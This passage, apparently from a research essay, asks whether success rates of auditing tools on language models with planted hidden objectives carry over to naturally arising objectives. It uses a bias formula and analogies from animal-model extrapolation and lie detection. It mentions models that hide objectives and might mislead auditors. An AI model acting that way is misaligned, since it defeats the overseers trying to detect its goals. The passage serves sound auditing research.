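A fairer comparison would ask auditors and lie judges the same kind of question. Auditors could say which models in a mixed set had been altered, and researchers could then calculate d′ as they do for lies. Or judges could get an open question. Mann and colleagues' participants answered 48 questions about protest before they lied about their views, so judges could watch the interviews and try to work out the real answers.

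### The same changes can produce opposite biases

Suppose that every made case has a natural counterpart, such as the same lie told without permission or the same objective acquired by accident. A method succeeds on a share p of the made cases. Some of these successes depend on clues that the researchers added, so the method would fail on the natural counterparts. Call that share of the successes f. Some of the failures happen because the researchers removed a clue or added an obstacle, so the method would succeed on the natural counterparts. Call that share of the failures g. Then

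natural rate = p − pf + (1 − p)g.

The formula subtracts the successes that would be lost and adds those that would be gained. Subtracting the natural rate from p gives the bias:

bias = pf − (1 − p)g.

All the numbers in this table are invented, with f = 0.3 and g = 0.2 throughout.

| Success on made cases (p) | Successes lost (pf) | Successes gained ((1 − p)g) | Natural rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
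| 60% | 18 points | 8 points | 50% | +10 points |
| 40% | 12 points | 12 points | 40% | 0 |
| 20% | 6 points | 16 points | 30% | −10 points |

The bias changes sign between methods, even though f and g stay the same, because a method that usually succeeds has more successes to lose and fewer failures that could become successes. The bias is zero when p = g/(f + g), which is 40% here. Made cases also exaggerate the difference between the methods, since the best and worst are 40 points apart on made cases but only 20 on natural ones.

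The same causes could therefore make auditors look too good and human judges look too bad, simply because auditors succeed more often. With the same f and g, an auditor who finds 58% of planted objectives would find 49% of natural ones. Judges who know the answer for 8% of laboratory lies and truths would know it for 24% of natural ones, which would raise their score from 54% to 62%. That improvement depends on the invented value of g, which is probably much too large for human judges, because the experiments on motivation found a gain of only about two points.

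The judges' random guesses have to be removed before anyone applies the formula. A judge who guesses every time will get the counterpart wrong for half the cases he judged correctly, and right for half the cases he judged incorrectly. Both f and g would then be 0.5, but neither would measure how the cases differ.

In practice, f and g will vary between methods, and this can change which method is best. Suppose text completion finds 80% of planted objectives, but 70% of those successes depend on documents that natural models don't have (f = 70%). If it would also succeed on the natural counterparts of 10% of its failures (g = 10%), it would find 26% of natural objectives. Suppose chatting with the model finds only 35% of planted objectives, with f and g both at 10%. It would find 38% of natural ones, so an auditor who chose between the two methods by their scores on planted objectives would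 choose the wrong one.

A researcher can't get f and g from the formula. To measure them, she would have to run the method on the natural counterparts and check its answers, and by then she would know the natural rate and wouldn't need the formula.

### The extrapolator's circle

Biologists have the same problem when they use animals to study human disease. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, argue that an animal is a good test of what will happen in people only if the two don't differ in ways that affect the result. Researchers can be confident of that only after testing people, but they use animals largely to avoid such tests. They seem to need the knowledge a model was meant to supply before they can know that the model is a good guide, a problem the philosopher Daniel Steel named the extrapolator's circle in *Across the Boundaries* (2008).

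Similar behaviour isn't enough to escape the circle. Pigs, rats and humans all make phenol easier to excrete by attaching another substance to it. Humans attach sulphate to 80% of the phenol and glucuronic acid to 12%, rats use the two about equally, and pigs attach glucuronic acid to 95%. LaFollette and Shanks call it a fallacy to infer that two animals work the same way because they achieve the same result. An auditor could make the same mistake with models. Szablewski and colleagues' submarine model organisms mentioned submarines about equally often, yet some were much easier to read than others. A planted objective could likewise produce the same behaviour as a natural one and still look different inside the model.

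Closely related cases can also give different results. In tests of whether substances cause cancer, rats and mice give the same result only 70% of the time. LaFollette and Shanks report that if rodents and humans agreed equally often, rodent tests would misclassify 30% of chemicals, with false alarms for 27% and missed dangers for 3%. In the formula, 27% is pf and 3% is (1 − p)g, so rodent tests would overstate the share of chemicals that cause cancer by 24 points. LaFollette and Shanks doubt that rodents and humans agree that often. AuditBench's main models were all copies of Llama with the same 14 behaviours, but the agent's success rate differed by 29 points between training recipes.

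Some scientists answer that they can rely on a method's record without knowing why it works. The philosopher Ronald Giere pointed out that all of the roughly 30 agents known to cause cancer in humans also cause it in rats at high doses. In reply, LaFollette and Shanks (1996), in *Evading Causal Disanalogy*, cite tests in which 19 of 20 substances that are probably harmless to people also caused cancer in rats. They add that if most of the known carcinogens came from one chemical family, success with them would be a poor guide to other chemicals. An auditing tool could have an equally misleading record. It might find every natural objective that people already know about, but also raise false alarms and miss other kinds.

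Researchers can also try to make their cases more natural. Laboratory mice are so uniform that they can be poor guides to other animals, so some biologists have begun exposing them to microbes again, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026). The same entry describes Nemati's objection that scientists who try to make laboratory behaviour more natural still decide what behaviour the animal can show. The trivia game and integrated training have the same limitation, since the experimenter arranges the temptation in the game and somebody still picks the objective in the training. Both are probably closer to natural cases than the methods they replace, but neither provides a way to measure how close.

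LaFollette and Shanks still think animals are useful for suggesting ideas to test in people. Planted objectives can be useful in the same way. A tool that works on them may be worth trying on natural objectives even if its success rate won't carry over.

### Comparing the two cases one stage at a time

Steel responds to the circle by arguing that researchers can learn enough about the target without learning everything about it. In his method, comparative process tracing, researchers first work out the chain of causes in the model, then compare it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, explains that the most useful stage to compare is a late one through which any effect has to pass. If the effect of the original cause reaches that stage in the target too, earlier differences between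 the model and the target haven't blocked it.

Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* describes in detail Steel's main example, a group of mould poisons called aflatoxins. They cause cancer in rats, but researchers had not found that they do so in mice. It would be unethical to feed aflatoxins to people to find out which animal is the better guide to humans, so researchers compared how the three species process them. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice made the poison harmless very effectively, but rats and humans didn't. In rats' liver cells, a product of the poison attached to DNA, and those cells had unusually many mutations of a particular kind. Researchers saw the same effect in human cells in the laboratory. They concluded that rats were the better guide, without giving anyone the poison or tracing the whole process in a living person.

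Auditors can make similar comparisons. A developer can check her model for the readable traces that narrow training leaves, even if she doesn't know whether it has a hidden objective. Minder and colleagues found almost none of these traces in ordinary chat models. For tools that depend on them, the chain of inference therefore seems to fail at that stage, at least if the objective arises in ordinary chat training.

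A developer can inspect other stages too. She can search her training data for documents describing the model's own behaviour that it could repeat through text completion. She can also test whether a model organism has lost abilities that her own model still has. The censored models can serve much the same purpose as the human cells, since researchers can try probes on them even though they don't have the hidden objectives that worry auditors most.

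The critics argue that danger makes liars afraid, that fear produces visible signs, and that those signs affect the judge's verdict. Researchers could test the first step without knowing who lied, by comparing the heart rates of volunteers and suspects. If suspects were no more frightened than volunteers, the critics' argument would fail at that step. Feeley did a rough version of this test for permission, comparing how nervous liars with and without it said they were. But self-reports are indirect, and *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* argues that extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar.

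The next link is harder to test. Even if suspects were found to be more frightened, researchers would still have to find out whether fear affects liars more than honest suspects, which requires knowing who lied. Proven cases can supply some of this evidence, but they leave out the liars who weren't caught. Steel's method therefore reduces the need for ground truth but doesn't remove it.

Khosrowi doubts that the method works as well for predictions. In the aflatoxin case, researchers had already seen people who were exposed to the poison and developed liver cancer, and wanted to know whether aflatoxin had contributed or hepatitis B was to blame. Prediction is harder because neither the cause nor its effect has yet appeared in the target. Khosrowi's example is a plan to give out bed nets against malaria in a place that has never had them. Health data from that place can't show whether people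 would hang the nets over their beds or use them for fishing.

Lie researchers are in the easier position because they can study recordings of real high-stakes lies, whereas auditors often want to know about objectives that may arise in models nobody has trained yet. Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the process separately, for instance by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes. A developer could similarly run one realistic stage of training with exploitable loopholes and see what traces it leaves. Khosrowi also suggests asking local people how they would use the nets, although he warns that they may have reasons to give misleading answers. An auditor who asked a model about its objectives would face the same risk, and she is partly trying to find out whether the model would mislead her.

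Even a successful comparison may not reveal the size of a bias. Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, explains that Steel's central theorem concerns whether a cause has any effect in the target. If the cause works in only one direction in the model, it also has an effect in the target as long as the causal chain is intact in some of the target's members. Natural objectives could meet that condition if one in a hundred left a readable trace, but an auditor who relied on the trace would miss the other 99.
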